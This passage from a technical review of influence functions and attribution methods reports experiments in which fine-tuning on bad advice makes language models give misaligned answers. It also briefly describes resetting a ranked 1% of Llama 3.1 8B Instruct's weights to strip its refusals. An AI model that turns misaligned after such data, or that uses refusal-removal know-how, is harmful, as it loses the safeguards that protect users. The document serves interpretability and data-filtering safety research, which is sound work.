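A more accurate curvature matrix need not give better predictions of retraining, because the influence formula has other errors. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing EK-FAC with ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC solution and refines it with a few hundred iterations on the Gauss-Newton matrix. They used the same damping for both. ASTRA had a higher LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results of retraining on random subsets, in almost every setting. It improved most on a convolutional image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where averaging ASTRA's scores over several trained models gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which may explain the large gain.

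They also restricted the scores to directions above a chosen curvature, using classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. Leaving out the flatter directions lowered the LDS considerably. This is consistent with the theory of random projection, in which directions much flatter than the damping hardly matter, because that theory concerns how well a projection reproduces the damped score, while LDS measures how well scores predict the results of retraining. In the two-parameter example, the flat direction contributes −2 to the true score but only −0.18 when the damping is 0.1. Damping has already removed most of that contribution, so a projection can lose the flat direction with little effect on the damped score.

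Hong and colleagues compared the simplifications one at a time on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They retrained about 5,000 models per setting to measure the LDS. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix generally did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. They also measured how far each approximate inverse was from undoing the Hessian. The table gives each simplification's share of the total increase in this error and of the total loss in LDS, for networks trained for 10 or 1,000 passes through the data.

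| Simplification | Matrix error, 10 passes | LDS loss, 10 passes | Matrix error, 1,000 passes | LDS loss, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Using EK-FAC within layers | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

A small matrix error can thus cause most of the loss in LDS, and a large one can cause very little. After 10 passes, replacing the Hessian accounted for only 4% of the error but 72% of the lost LDS. Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the error and most of the lost LDS, but the eigenvalues' share of the lost LDS was always below half. The networks were also tiny, and instead of using damping, the researchers discarded all directions with a curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value, which may have affected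 some matrices more than others.

In language models, correcting the eigenvalues seems to matter less. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. They checked whether influence scores could find these sentences when the model needed the construction. K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked the sentences almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. On average, 55.9% of K-FAC's ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction, compared with 56.1% for EK-FAC. Damping may have hidden some of the difference, since it makes errors in small eigenvalues matter less.

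They found larger differences between K-FAC and cheaper methods. K-FAC was the best of three methods and gradient similarity was the worst on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar, which combines random projection with a curvature matrix built from the projected gradients, was the best at finding sentences that support facts. However, these tests measure retrieval, and a sentence without the construction may still have a large effect on the model. Sindlinger and colleagues found that many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant.

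*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these methods with retraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257, TrackStar 0.184 and MAGIC 0.983. TrackStar and EK-FAC differ in both projection and curvature matrix, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC doesn't show how much a better curvature matrix would help, because MAGIC also follows the actual training run. LDS also doesn't measure how often individual scores have the right sign.

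### Normalised gradients

Examples with unusually large gradients can dominate a ranking, so some researchers divide each gradient by its length. Sindlinger and colleagues do this after multiplying the gradients by the inverse square root of the approximate curvature matrix. The score is then the cosine in the inverse-curvature metric, which the sign condition also uses. If a researcher knew k for that matrix, any normalised score above k in absolute value would be certain to have the correct sign.

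Normalisation never changes the sign of a score, because lengths are positive, but it can change how the training examples rank. Suppose two training examples have scores of 3 and 1 for the same query. If the first example's gradient is 6 times as long as the second's, the normalised scores are in the ratio 0.5 to 1, and the second example ranks higher. Normalising only the query's gradient would not change the ranking for that query.

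This probably explains a pattern Sindlinger and colleagues found when they looked for sentences that had taught a model facts. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the ten highest-ranked sentences. Most of these fragments mentioned a relevant name, and the researchers attribute their high ranks to normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

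Researchers also use "normalisation" to mean a different operation, dividing each parameter's gradient by its own typical size. This acts like a change of curvature and can reverse signs. In the two-parameter example, dividing the second entry of both gradients by 0.1 changes their dot product from +0.98 to −1.

Normalising gradients by length can also reverse the sign of an average score. Quirke and colleagues give an example configuration that normalises the gradients of many queries and uses their average. Suppose a training example scores +3 on a query whose gradient has length 6, and −1 on a query whose gradient has length 1. The average score is +1. Dividing each score by its query gradient's length gives +0.5 and −1, which average −0.25.

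## Safety claims that need only a sign or an order

Many safety decisions don't depend on the size of a score. For example, a developer who wants to delete a fifth of a fine-tuning set only needs to know which dialogues do the most harm. Four common claims depend on different properties of a score, and an error has different consequences for each.

| Claim | What the score must get right | Cost of an error |
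|---|---|---|
| This dialogue pushes the model towards misbehaviour | Sign | The developer deletes data that protected the model |
| This head suppresses refusals | Sign | Disabling the head makes the model refuse less, not more |
| Remove these dialogues first | Order, from most to least harmful | Harmful dialogues stay in the set while others go |
| Test these heads exactly | Order by absolute size | The researcher never tests an important head |

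A few wrong signs matter little when a developer deletes many examples at once. Suppose that each of 100 dialogues changes the rate of misbehaviour by 0.01 percentage points. If all 100 are harmful, deleting them lowers the rate by 1 point. If 10 are protective, the rate still falls by 0.8 points, and it rises only if more than half are protective. But if 10% of the signs are wrong, one in ten claims about a single dialogue is the opposite of the truth. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to unwarranted blame, unfair compensation or the removal of the wrong data.

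### Screening before exact tests

For components, researchers can check the sign directly. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by the absolute value of their attribution patching scores and then patching them exactly, starting from the top. If a head ranks high by mistake, researchers run one unnecessary patch and find that its effect is small. A wrong sign does no harm at this stage either, because the patch also gives the correct sign.

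Exact tests can't recover a head that the screen left out. Suppose that 20 of a model's 1,000 heads matter, and that the 50 highest-scoring heads include 16 of them. Patching all 50 removes the 34 false positives from the list, but the other 4 important heads are still missing. When heads are ranked by signed score, for example to find those that suppress refusals, a wrong sign can also cause the screen to miss a head.

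To look for missed components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the untested ones. A random half of the untested heads has a 50% chance of including any particular head, so the chance that ten random halves all miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If no subset changes the output much, a large missed effect is unlikely, unless other heads in the same subset cancel it.

Refusal is hard to screen for because it extends over many tokens, while attribution patching usually compares just two tokens' scores. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scored features, which are directions that a separate network (the sparse autoencoder) extracts from a model's activations. Attribution patching often picked irrelevant features unless the researchers first restricted the candidates to those most similar to a known refusal direction. This restriction removes false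 positives, but it also excludes any feature that affects refusal but points in a different direction.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) warns that the attribution score and causal effect of a component in a refusal circuit can have opposite signs. The researchers first measured the exact effects of whole layers and then used attribution patching within the five layers with the largest effects. A layer that contains one head promoting refusal and another suppressing it could have a small total effect, in which case this procedure would miss both heads.

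### Ranking bad advice

For training data, the exact test is retraining, so researchers usually test groups of examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* does this for emergent misalignment. The researchers used three sets of 6,000 dialogues in which an assistant gives wrong advice about cars, careers or education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 dialogues from one set and asked it 44 questions ten times each. The questions included what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted ratings below 3 as misaligned.

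More than 95% of the answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned after fine-tuning on the career advice. The researchers then scored every dialogue with influence functions, removed a fifth of the dialogues and trained again. They ran each experiment 12 times, once for each combination of four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. For comparison, they ranked the dialogues with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text without access to the fine-tuned model.

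| Career dialogues removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the top and bottom of a ranking doesn't test its middle, so the researchers sorted the dialogues into ten equal groups by score and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment rose with the score, though not at every step. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the lowest-scoring group gave a misalignment rate 20 percentage points lower, and training on the highest-scoring group gave a rate 20 points higher. This is good evidence that the scores order large groups correctly, but the experiment doesn't test the order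 of the 590 dialogues within each group.

The ranking didn't depend much on accurate curvature. Gradient similarity, which uses no curvature matrix, did almost as well as EK-FAC across the three sets of advice. A dialogue's length and the model's loss on it predicted little or nothing. The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant, or when they calculated the scores from only half of the evaluation questions.

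WildGuard classified all the dialogues in these experiments as unsafe, so it could rank them only by its confidence. Because this put it at a disadvantage, the researchers also tested an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth. A classifier can therefore recognise bad advice almost perfectly and still be worse than EK-FAC at predicting which advice does the most damage.

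The dialogues with the highest scores tended to be more blatantly wrong and overconfident. In one, the assistant tells a job seeker to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the lowest-scoring dialogues, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course, and the assistant recommends one for beginners. These qualities explained only part of the ranking. Selecting data by a language model's ratings of wrongness, overconfidence and similar qualities changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence.

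The order also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, using gradient similarity. In every model, removing the highest-scoring fifth of the dialogues led to less misalignment than removing the lowest-scoring fifth. But the dialogues in each fifth often differed between models. For the car advice, most rank correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for the other two sets some were negative. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

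Scores from one model helped to filter data for another, but usually less than the second model's own scores. Transfer worked better in one direction than the other, and models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families. A list of the most dangerous examples for one model is therefore a reasonable starting point for another, but a developer would have to retrain the second model to check it.

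### Why a low score doesn't mean harmless

Removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the dialogues raised misalignment, so those dialogues seem to have protected the model. But they still contain bad advice, and a model trained on only the lowest-scoring 5% still gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with up to 60% for a model trained on only the highest-scoring 5%.

Both results can be true if weak examples dilute strong ones. Suppose the rate of misaligned answers equals the average "strength" of the training examples, half of which have a strength of 60% and half 30%. The full set gives a rate of 45%. Deleting the weaker half raises the rate to 60%, but training on the weaker half alone still gives 30%, far above the original model's rate of less than 5%.

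Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation. Under this averaging rule, removing the lowest-scoring fifth would raise the rate from 45% to 55% only if that fifth had a strength of about 5%. The lowest-scoring 5% produced a rate of 20%, which is much higher. The low-scoring dialogues may therefore interact with the others during training, but the researchers point out that their scores can't detect such interactions.

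A small part of the data may be almost harmless. When the researchers trained the model on the lowest-scoring 1%, repeated to match the number of steps used for the full set, misalignment barely rose. The highest-scoring 1%, repeated in the same way, produced most of the misalignment that the full set did.

Influence functions themselves place zero at the average of the training set. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all n examples add up to zero. Adding up the influence formula over the whole training set therefore gives

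Σᵢ influence of zᵢ on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0.

This holds for any behaviour f. If any dialogue has a positive score, at least one other must have a negative score, even if every dialogue in the set would misalign a model. Giving all examples the same extra weight doesn't move the minimum, so a score only measures an example against the rest of the set. A negative score means the dialogue raises f less than an average one. The scores in the bad-advice experiments needn't add up to exactly zero, because the researchers trained for a single pass through the data and normalised the gradients, but the comparison is similar.

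In the mixture of good and bad advice, training on the lowest-scoring fifth caused no misalignment, because about 96% of that fifth was good advice. In another dataset, the lowest-scoring examples could be harmful, only less so than the rest. A developer can use the order to decide what to delete first, but can only learn whether the remaining data are safe by testing the retrained model.

### How centring the query moves zero

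The sign of a score also depends on the query, the behaviour whose gradient enters the influence formula. In the bad-advice experiments, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question from the misaligned model. They weighted each answer by its rating minus the question's average rating, so misaligned and aligned answers have opposite signs in the query.

Write rᵢ for how misaligned answer i is, r̄ for the average over the answers to the same question, and kᵢ for a training example's influence on the log-probability of answer i. Then

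uncentred score = Σᵢ rᵢkᵢ

centred score = Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)kᵢ = uncentred score − r̄ Σᵢ kᵢ.

Suppose a question has one answer with a misalignment of 9 and another with a misalignment of 1, so the average is 5.

| Training example | Influence on the misaligned answer | Influence on the aligned answer | Uncentred score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 21 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

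Example A makes both answers more likely, perhaps because it teaches the model to give advice at all, but it favours the aligned answer. The uncentred score counts the general increase as a push towards misalignment. The centred score removes whatever affects both answers equally, so example B, which favours neither answer, scores exactly zero.

Centring also reverses the order of A and B, because it subtracts a different amount, r̄ Σᵢ kᵢ, for each training example. A researcher who reports a ranking should therefore state whether the query was centred.

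### Scores for a concept

An influence query made of particular answers can pick out training examples that share only incidental content with those answers. *Concept Influence* therefore measures the influence of training data on a concept. It sets the behaviour f to the dot product v · a(x), where v is a direction in one layer's activations that represents a trait such as "evil", and a(x) is that layer's activations on a test text x. The rest of the influence formula stays the same.

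In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, while the concept scores traced it to data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers tested the ranking by removing data from four datasets and retraining. Each dataset was half ordinary and half misaligned, with the misaligned half containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths solutions with mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting, and the concept scores separated harmful from harmless data better than ordinary influence functions did. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full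 set. Training on the full code dataset gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a high-scoring subset of it gave about ten times that.

They also derived two faster scores by dropping the curvature matrix and most of the gradient calculation. Here y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the answer the model would give to the same prompt x.

| Score | Formula | Time for 1,000 examples |
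|---|---|---|
| Concept influence | influence formula with f = v · a | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | v · a(x, y) | 57 seconds |

The two fast scores have different zero points. If the projection on the "evil" direction is 5 for the training answer and 6 for the model's own answer, the vector filter gives +5 and the projection difference gives −1. The sign of the projection difference is more useful for predicting the effect of training, because it compares the training answer with what the model would already do. A positive vector filter score may mean only that the prompt is about an unpleasant subject.

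The fast scores worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, but it did best on a real fine-tuning set of human-written conversations. Training on all of this set raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8.

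Two rankings can both pass such a test and still differ a lot. Concept influence and ordinary influence functions both found data whose removal reduced the trait, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

Removing training data tests the overall sign convention. The published formula for concept influence lacks the minus sign found in the ordinary influence formula. If its training gradient is the gradient of the loss, as in the researchers' later derivation, a positive score would mark an example that weakens the concept. Removing the highest-ranked data weakened the trait, so the experiments evidently used the right sign, but a reader who applied the printed formula could get every sign wrong.

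### Testing the sign on known data

Sindlinger and colleagues knew which data had taught each grammatical construction in their experiments, so they also tested whether scores are positive where they should be. Each test used a pair of sentences that differ only in the relevant construction, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". They subtracted a training sentence's influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one. This contrast works like centring, since anything that affects both sentences equally cancels out.

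They expected the average contrast to be clearly positive for training sentences with the construction and about zero or lower for the rest. They replaced the second condition with a comparison of the two averages, because any fixed threshold "would itself require justification". Most combinations of construction, method and dataset size passed. The exceptions were gradient similarity on words that usually need a negative, such as "anymore", and both gradient similarity and K-FAC on reflexives such as "himself".

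An average can be positive even if many individual signs are wrong, so the researchers also looked at the ten training sentences with the highest contrast for each query. In the largest model, for phrases such as "there are few", up to 86% of these sentences contained the construction. The share was up to 51% for questions and for words such as "anymore", and at most 30% for reflexives. A simple keyword search that used the same contrast found reflexives every time.

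The contrast requires a matching wrong sentence, which a researcher investigating real misbehaviour may not have. Ranking by influence on the right sentence alone worked about as well for the "there are" phrases and for questions, but reflexives and words such as "anymore" required the contrast.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used retraining to test whether sentences that rank as influential for a grammatical construction, but don't contain it, really affect a model. For each of 15 constructions, they removed the 60,000 most influential of these sentences, about 2.5% of the training text. Accuracy on the construction fell by a median of 12 percentage points more (range 3 to 44) than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Accuracy on the other constructions fell by a median of only 0.3 points, so the removed sentences weren't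 simply useful for everything.

For 14 of the 15 constructions, less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the construction. If a model learns misbehaviour in a similar way, deleting only the text that shows the misbehaviour would leave most of the influential data in place. This is a reason to rank the whole dataset, not just the examples a classifier flagged. However, the models were small and the behaviours were grammatical, so the proportions may differ for misaligned behaviour in a large model.

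### Exact scores that give the wrong direction

A score without approximation error can still mislead a reader who has a different comparison in mind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a strong version of this for methods that score a model's inputs, such as the income on a loan application or the pixels of an image. The user wants to know about a local change, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise the chance of approval.

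Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus the average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over the possible combinations of other features.

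With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score. If the input is 0 and the baseline is −1, the score is f(0) − f(−1). Consider two models with f(0) = 0 and f(−1) = −1, so that both get a score of +1. The first is a straight line. The second rises from −1 to 0.2 as the input goes from −1 to −0.2, and then falls, passing through 0 at an input of 0. No one can tell from the score whether a small increase in the input from 0 will raise the output, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

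The theorem has two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that reasonably large neural networks satisfy. Now suppose that a user tries to tell rising models from falling ones with a test that uses only the score. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct verdict for any rising model, and sensitivity the lowest for any falling model. Then

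specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee better than guessing. But it describes the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't imply that the signs are wrong half the time in the networks people train.

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case with simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. Suppose n is 2 and the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. If a is 1, the slope at the input is +1, but the score is the model's output at the input minus its mean output over the baseline, which is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The sign is wrong whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

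The general result puts the error rate between 25% and 50%. As stated, it restricts only the average of xⁿ over the baseline, but it also needs a condition on the average of x. For example, if every baseline input is 0.87, the sign is wrong for only about 1% of the models with n = 2. Whether an exact method is reliable can therefore depend on the choice of baseline.

The experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would give a higher average output than lowering it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The gradient is always reliable for a small enough change,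 but a 10% change may be too large.

The theorem concerns inputs, but the same confusion can arise with components. The invented head with a logit difference of 3t − 2t² has an exact patch effect of +1 but a slope of −1 at the clean end, so a researcher who amplifies its clean output to strengthen the behaviour would weaken it. A claim like "this head suppresses refusals" should therefore specify the intervention, because the effect of removing a head doesn't determine the effect of turning it up slightly.

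### Replies to the impossibility theorem

One reply is to restrict the models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete for a fixed baseline, are linear, and give a score of zero to any feature that never affects the output. They show that for smooth models, each score equals the feature's slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the scores also change in a controlled way when the model changes, the remainder is at most

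½ × L × d × M,

where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the model, and L measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the model. For a nearly linear model, the remainder is small and the score does give the local direction. A limit on the slope alone isn't enough, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out. The bound grows with the number of features, so it is weak for images and text. Taimeskhanov and Garreau themselves conclude that the usual requirements are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity in their own framework.

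*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that a score has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, and sensibly asks researchers to report those choices. The theorem limits what a user can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP, which satisfy both of its requirements. The survey instead describes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

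*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally good model on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change between them.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to query the model directly. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, a user can try n random values within a distance δ of the current one. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, the user detects an effect of size ε with probability

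1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five random values give a probability of 92%. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 evaluations to exceed 90%, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

Bilodeau and colleagues also call for methods that optimise the user's task directly. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as an example. The method learns one score per component, so that keeping the k highest-scoring components and replacing the rest preserves the behaviour for many values of k. During training, component i, with score sᵢ, keeps a share σ(sᵢ + c) of its original activity, where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and the method sets c so that the shares add up to k. Adding 5 to every score lowers c by 5 and leaves the shares unchanged.

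The method therefore learns an order without a zero point. Arora and colleagues used a version of it to rank the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by their role in refusals. Resetting the top 1% to the values they had before instruction training removed refusals while keeping the model's capabilities. This supports a claim about which weights to change first. The ranking doesn't identify weights that suppress refusals, because a negative score has no special meaning.

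## Safety claims that need magnitudes

A developer who knows which weights to change first may still not know how much the change will achieve. Suppose a model complies with 8% of harmful requests in a test, and the developer will release it only if the rate is below 5%. Based on an attribution score, the developer expects disabling a pathway to lower the rate by 4 points. If the score has the right sign but is twice the size of the true effect, the rate falls only to 6%.

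An accurate ranking doesn't establish the size of an effect. In the bad-advice experiments, influence scores ranked the dialogues well, but removing the top fifth lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only about 5 percentage points.

### Ratios, shares and growth

A claim that one head matters twice as much as another is only sound if the ratio of their scores is right. If every score is half the true effect, the ratio is still correct, but errors that differ between heads can change which one appears to matter more. For example, in Zhang and Wang's results, head L4H11 had an exact effect of 0.765 but a score of only 0.174. A head with an accurate score of 0.35 would appear to matter twice as much as L4H11 but would actually matter less than half as much.

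A claim that a circuit accounts for some percentage of a behaviour also means little unless the researcher states what total the percentage refers to. Suppose two heads change the logit difference by +3 and −2, for a net effect of +1. The first head accounts for 300% of the net effect, or 60% of the sum of the absolute effects. A circuit can also consist of real causes of a behaviour and still account for little of it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in one line of work, the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that they restored about a fifth of the behaviour.

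Comparing approximate scores between two versions of a model requires the error to be the same in both. Suppose a head's true effect is 0.8 in both versions, but attribution patching captures half of it in the old version and three quarters in the new one. The scores would be 0.4 and 0.6, and a researcher would report that the effect grew by 50% when it had not changed.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition that makes such claims testable. Scores are faithful, for a given model and family of interventions, if they predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance. The choice of interventions also matters. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which presents a statistical test of whether a simplified model responds to interventions as the original does, notes that mild and severe interventions test different claims.

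### Absence as a bound

Calling a dangerous pathway negligible means claiming that its effect is below some limit. A score near zero doesn't establish this unless the score's error also has a limit. If the score is 0.01 and the error is at most 0.05, the effect could be as large as 0.06. Influence scores are especially unsafe as upper limits because they often underestimate the effect of removing a group of training examples.

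The claim that nothing outside a circuit matters is harder to support, because it covers many components at once. Each row of the table describes a different set of components outside a circuit, whose effects are additive.

| Effects outside the circuit | Largest single effect | Effect of all together | Largest effect of any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at +0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
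| 50 at +0.01 and 50 at −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, patching the components one at a time shows no effect above 0.01, although together they change the output by 1. In the second, patching both components at once changes nothing, although either alone changes the output by 0.5. If further training weakened only one of them, the other's effect would no longer be fully cancelled. The components in the last row pass both the individual and the joint test, yet half of them together have an effect of 0.5. A claim of absence should therefore specify whether its limit applies to each component, to all of them together or to every possible group.

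### How attribution graphs assign weights

Most of these claims come from attribution graphs, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2025. A graph shows the steps a model took to produce one token, with a number on every step. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the model's MLP layers using features, most of which are inactive on any given token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

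A replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP layer's output. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still gives a figure of about 50%.

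To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. This guarantees that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

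With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a linear function of the earlier features' activity. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

edge weight = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of the source and wₛₜ adds up the connections along every linear path between the two. If the source has an activity of 2 and reaches the target with a strength of 0.3 through the residual stream and 0.1 through an attention head, the edge weight is 0.8. Like an attribution patching score, this is a gradient times an activation. It gives the amount by which the target's input would fall if the source were inactive and everything held fixed stayed fixed.

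Most features affect the output through several steps, so the researchers also compute an indirect influence. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and place the results in a matrix A. Multiplying the rescaled weights along a path gives the strength of that path, and the sum over all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

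Suppose a node has incoming edges of +0.8, −0.5 and +0.2, for a total input of 0.5. Dividing each edge's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, 1.5, gives 53%, 33% and 13%. Taking absolute values keeps opposing causes visible, since edges of +0.5 and −0.5 would each get half of the influence instead of cancelling out. But features with 80% of the influence don't necessarily produce 80% of the behaviour. In this example, the −0.5 edge has a third of the influence but reduces the node's total input.

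### What the error nodes leave out

The parts the transcoder failed to reconstruct appear in the graph as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see that they affect the output but not what caused them or what they represent. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come directly from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced back through the graph to the words of the prompt. Suppose the output gets 20% of its input from error nodes and the rest from one feature, which itself gets 20% of its input from error nodes and the rest from the prompt. Completeness is then 0.80, but the replacement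 score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

One published graph has scores close to this example, with a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. It covers a single prompt and uses the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model. For the same prompt, a graph based on a separate transcoder for each layer has almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Even the better graph fails to trace 39% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. With that much influence untraced, the model could have a dangerous pathway that the graph doesn't show.

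The problem was worst on a safety-relevant prompt, a request for password-stealing software disguised with scrambled spelling. Haiku refused the request, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The researchers also prune the graphs to make them readable, by default keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence. On one prompt, this left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a setting that kept 236 nodes. Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes. If it did so here, it removed about 500 nodes, which together had about 20% of the influence, or an average of 0.04% each.

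By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents facts about someone, the cause may be that a "can't answer" feature was inactive, in which case the default graph would have no node for it.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They multiply the activity of a group of related features by some factor over a range of layers, keep the attention patterns fixed, and observe the later features and the output.

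The effects were usually in the predicted direction. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppressing the features for "Digital" or those for "Analytics" weakened the features that promote words starting with "DA", as the graph implied. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the calculation of the last digit but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, so the model answered 98 instead of 95.

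These experiments hardly test the sizes. In most of them, the researchers multiplied the features' activity by a negative number instead of setting it to zero. In a linear model, multiplying a feature's activity by M changes its target's input by (M − 1) times the edge weight, so a factor of −1 should have twice the effect of switching the feature off, and a factor of −5 should have six times the effect. For a feature that promotes an "A" as the second letter, a factor of −1 had only a minor effect, and the researchers needed −5 to see a clear one. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

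Some of the agreement is also automatic, because when attention is fixed, a direct edge describes a linear effect that the intervention almost has to reproduce. If a graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A meaningfully tests only the predicted effect on C.

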